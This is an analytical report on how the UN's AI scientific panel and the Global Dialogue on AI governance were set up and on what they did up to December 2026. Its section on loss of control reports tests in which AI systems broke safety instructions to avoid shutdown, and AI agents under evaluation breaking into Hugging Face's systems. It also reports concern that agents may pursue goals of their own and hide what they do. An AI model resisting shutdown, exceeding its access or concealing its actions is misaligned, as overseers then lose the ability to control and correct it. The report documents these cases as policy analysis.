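Governments first acted on the two recommendations that required the least of them. In the Global Digital Compact, adopted three days after the final report came out, UN member states decided to set up a scientific panel on AI and start a global dialogue on its governance. Diplomats had presumably settled on both ideas while the Advisory Body was still drafting. Member states took up less of the Advisory Body's economic argument. In *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It* (2026), Bradley McNeil, a doctoral researcher at McMaster University, noted that the body's worries about concentrated power were largely absent from the Compact.

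### From the Compact to resolution 79/325

The Compact left the design of both bodies to later talks, which Costa Rica and Spain led for eight months. According to *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue* (Rahimi-Midani, 2025), governments invited civil society, academics and companies to the talks only twice, for a couple of hours each time.

The main dispute was about how much control governments should have over the panel. Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries before joining the Council on Foreign Relations, recalled that the bloc wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and play a larger part in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Iran declared that the selection of experts "must remain firmly under the authority of Member States", and Rahimi-Midani thought others quietly shared this view.

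Member states compromised in resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The Secretary-General runs an open call for experts to join the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel) and recommends 40 of them, giving "due consideration" to governments' nominees. The General Assembly then appoints them. Governments therefore make the final decision on who joins the UN Panel but have no say in what it writes. Member states adopted the text by consensus on 26 August 2025. According to the UN record of that meeting, Iraq's delegate, speaking for the developing countries, stressed sovereignty and capacity-building, while Denmark's, speaking for the European Union, stressed scientific independence.

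Governments gave both bodies less to do than the Advisory Body had proposed. The Global Dialogue meets once a year, for up to two days, instead of twice. The UN Panel must give governments one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, and its members can add thematic briefs when they see a need. Governments dropped the proposed quarterly digests, and the resolution does not mention the voluntary sharing of AI incidents between governments or the "watching brief" on whether the world needs an AI agency. The resolution does give companies and civil society groups a larger role than the Advisory Body had proposed, with a place in the plenary instead of a separate part of the session.

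Governments also tightened the exclusion of military AI during negotiations. In June 2025, the draft before the UN General Assembly stated that the resolution "focuses on" the non-military domain. By July, the text also limited "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue" to that domain, and this wording remained in the final text. The change extended the limit from the resolution itself to the work done under it. The Panel has since left out autonomous weapons entirely, as well as chemical and biological risks where they concern the military. The Advisory Body had suggested a civilian focus for the AI office only.

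Neither body received a budget. The General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to support them "within existing resources" and encouraged states, companies and foundations to donate, provided the donations are public. Frazier had considered such voluntary funding a weakness of the IPCC. According to Oweke, governments were also unwilling to let the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies run the secretariat, because UN agencies compete for mandates and money. They preferred to draw on a working group of many agencies. The office still coordinates the secretariat, which includes members from UNESCO and the UN's telecommunications agency, according to the UN's *FAQ*.

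### Choosing the 40 members

The open call ran for about five weeks in the autumn of 2025 and drew over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries. The 40 people selected, 19 women and 21 men, come from 37 countries. Eight are from Africa and nine are from G7 countries.

No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation. Rahimi-Midani feared that this rule would exclude world-class experts, which seems unlikely with about 65 applications for every place. But the rule has the drawback of limiting how many members come from the countries where most of the relevant work happens. Chinese and American companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, yet China and the United States have two members each, the same as Germany, and together make up only a tenth of the UN Panel.

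The General Assembly voted on the appointments on 12 February 2026 at the request of the United States, which had let the resolution pass by consensus six months earlier. The vote was 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. According to the UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, the American representative called the UN Panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. Neither body can make rules, so the charge of regulation does not fit. Her objection that AI lies outside the UN's core work is more serious, and closer to Kerry's. The record does not include a reason for Paraguay's vote.

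Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. Ukraine's representative supported the UN Panel but had "serious reservations" about the expert Russia nominated, citing the expert's links to Russian state institutions.

Oweke worried about what would happen after the appointments. Too much government influence over a scientific body makes its findings less credible, but governments may ignore a body over which they have no influence. The IPCC handles this by letting governments help define its questions and approve its summaries. The UN Panel has no such arrangement. Governments could not agree on its working methods, so they passed a vague resolution and left the 40 members to write their own rules. Most of the members are new to UN politics, and they meet mainly online. At the February meeting, Britain's representative urged them to publish the rules.

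Governments had agreed more easily on independence from companies, but Oweke counted four members whose main jobs are at large American technology firms. In September 2026, Ahmed alleged in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* that the UN Panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Whether or not the allegation has merit, a body that depends on donations will keep attracting such complaints. The resolution requires members to disclose conflicts of interest, but asks only that donors' contributions be public.

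### The preliminary report

The UN Panel elected the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs and released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, with a comprehensive one due in 2027. The members repeated the Advisory Body's claim of "broad, but not unilateral" agreement.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) reported that the United States had 75 per cent of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, China had 15 per cent, and all other countries together had 10 per cent. Private companies produced 91 per cent of that year's notable models. Several steps in the AI supply chain depend on a single firm with at least 80 per cent of the world market, such as Nvidia in the design of AI chips. The Advisory Body measured concentration differently in 2024, so these figures cannot show whether concentration has grown.

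The members also warned that a country relying on foreign models and cloud services may gain access to AI while "losing practical control" over standards and safeguards. Timcke had made much the same complaint about the final report.

They were less careful when they wrote, citing a 2025 report by the UN's trade and development agency, that 118 countries "are not engaged in major AI governance discussions". The figure appears to be the Advisory Body's count of states outside seven selected initiatives, but the quoted wording omits that limit. By July 2026 the description was also out of date, since every UN member state could join the Global Dialogue.

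The members were more cautious in the section on evidence gaps. They could not say whether productivity gains on single tasks will add up to growth across an economy, or how far AI raises the risk that non-state groups will create a pandemic. On jobs, they cited both an American study that found a relative fall of about 15 per cent in employment among young workers in occupations exposed to AI and Danish data that showed almost no effect. Nabil had asked for this kind of open disagreement. They also counted over 40 types of instrument for governing AI and found little evidence about which ones work.

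Kerry had doubted that a panel could assess a field in which companies hold the data, and the members largely confirmed that this was difficult. Developers design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share. The members wrote that assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". The report's account of how well AI can find software flaws relies heavily on publications by Anthropic, which built the model in question, and Mozilla, which used it to test Firefox. This information was useful to governments, but the UN Panel had no power to check it.

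### The Geneva meeting

The UN Panel presented the report at the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*, by CADE, a civil society project on digital policy. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) had described the Dialogue as the first international AI forum where all 193 member states sat at the same table. Participation was still much broader than in the forums of 2019 to 2024. Even if all 30 absent states were among the Advisory Body's 118, about 88 of the 118 would have attended.

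More than 1,000 organisations from outside government took part, although Rahimi-Midani had feared an "intergovernmental echo chamber". The organisers received over 1,500 written submissions beforehand. In these, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most of the other groups put safety first.

The meeting produced no negotiated agreement. Its main product was a summary by the co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, who saw four areas of "emerging convergence". As the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists them, they are:

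- AI's promise for development, provided that countries weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access
- the need for investment and cooperation to close gaps in computing power, data and skills
- human rights, and particularly the protection of children
- the need for international cooperation, with the UN as a place to convene it

Safe, secure and trustworthy AI had been one of the four themes on the agenda, but none of the four areas is specifically about the safety of advanced systems. Although civil society and companies were well represented at the meeting, the summary seems closer to the governments' ranking than to theirs.

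At the opening, Guterres proposed a child safety pledge and asked that all AI data centres run on renewable energy by 2030. He also renewed his call for controls on autonomous weapons, although the forum is not permitted to discuss them. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke in favour of AI adoption and economic growth.

At a closed discussion that Brookings, Kerry's institution, held later in July, several participants were optimistic, and more than one thought that governments of the Global South had gained their first real chance to shape the direction of AI governance. Others found the Geneva talks abstract and doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much in September unless China and the United States cooperated on specific problems.

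The ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea will co-chair the second session in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Their job is harder than their predecessors' because the resolution gives them the task of getting governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities. The resolution schedules no later session. Member states can decide whether to continue both bodies when they review the Compact at the General Assembly session that begins in 2027, although the terms of the UN Panel's members run to February 2029.

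### Loss of control and the thresholds for an agency

The Advisory Body had named three developments that might justify an agency: the prospect of uncontrollable AI, the use of systems that nobody can trace to an owner, and signs of superintelligence. The UN Panel reported findings relevant to all three but did not judge whether any of them had arisen.

In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI was much more worried about control of AI than the Advisory Body was in 2024. The panel wrote that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that the gap between AI's abilities and the management of its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It cited laboratory tests in which AI systems broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down. In the panel's press release (2026), Bengio added that science cannot guarantee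 that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, either by itself or in the hands of malicious users.

The members went further in September, after AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced their first thematic brief, which was about this incident. Bengio said that three conditions for losing control had come together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. The immediate lesson was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity, but current training methods may also lead agents to adopt goals of their own and hide what they do, which would be more serious.

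The Advisory Body's first threshold requires only the prospect of uncontrollable systems, and the brief comes close to describing that prospect. In it, the UN Panel's 40 scientists and other experts say that nobody can reliably promise control. This does not mean that control has been lost, and the brief does not predict a severe loss of control. The brief also deserves a little more caution than an annual report, because the UN Panel released it unedited and, as Oweke had pointed out, thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny.

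The evidence on the second threshold is weaker. The preliminary report warns that agents can cause harm "without an identifiable human in the loop", and that developers who publish their models for download cannot monitor how people use them. But an unsupervised agent may still have an identifiable owner, as the agents in the Hugging Face incident did. On the third threshold, the members cited tests in which AI agents beat human researchers on engineering tasks of up to two hours but did less well on eight-hour tasks. They noted that AI had improved since those tests, but did not report superintelligence.

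None of this starts a formal process, because the UN Panel may not prescribe policy and member states make that decision. Guterres came closest to starting one on 23 November 2026, when he called on governments after a summit on AI safety in Barbados to begin talks on a multilateral framework for managing AI's risks (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). He leaves office at the end of December, so pursuing the idea will be up to his successor.

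### The other five recommendations

| Recommendation | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Preliminary report in July 2026 and first brief in September; comprehensive report due in 2027 |
| Policy dialogue | First session in July 2026; second due in May 2027 |
| Standards exchange | Not in resolution 79/325, though the Global Dialogue covers the compatibility of national approaches |
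| Capacity development network | Not in the resolution, which encourages UN agencies to help within their existing resources |
| Global fund | Still a proposal in July 2026 |
| Global data framework | Not in the resolution, though the Global Dialogue covers open data |
| AI office | Not in the resolution; the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies does part of the job |

These proposals can be carried out without the resolution, so their absence from it does not mean that governments have rejected them or that nobody is working on them. For example, the UN's telecommunications agency held a workshop on AI testing and benchmarking in Geneva that July that overlapped with the intended work of the standards exchange.

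Coordination, the purpose of the AI office, has since become harder. The same agency helped launch a commission of about 44 members, including heads of state and technology executives. Later in July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed. One participant in the Brookings discussion thought the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing institutions, like the conductor of an orchestra, without creating new frameworks. The Advisory Body had a similar job in mind for the office.

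In a 2026 speech covered in Digital Watch's *Keynote-António Guterres*, the Secretary-General called for $3 billion for the proposed fund to build AI capacity in developing countries. This is at least three times the Advisory Body's estimate of the annual need. The UN Panel wrote in July that such a fund "may help".

McNeil thought the fund might make poorer countries more dependent on the large technology companies whose dominance the UN Panel had just criticised, if those companies contribute computing time, models and training. Even a data centre built by a local company may run on Nvidia's chips, Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud services and OpenAI's models. McNeil argued more broadly that the UN treats spreading AI quickly and reducing market concentration as one goal, when they are different goals.

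The warning is reasonable, because the Advisory Body had counted contributions in kind towards its estimate. McNeil also faulted the UN Panel for not recommending reforms that would redistribute control. This criticism is less fair because the Panel's mandate forbids prescriptions, although members who were willing to praise the fund could also have discussed its risks. Those risks depend largely on what the fund would buy. Credits for a company's cloud service last only as long as the company allows. The UN Panel noted that a developer cannot take back a model that a country has downloaded, and that the country can keep sensitive data within its borders. But users can also remove the model's safeguards.
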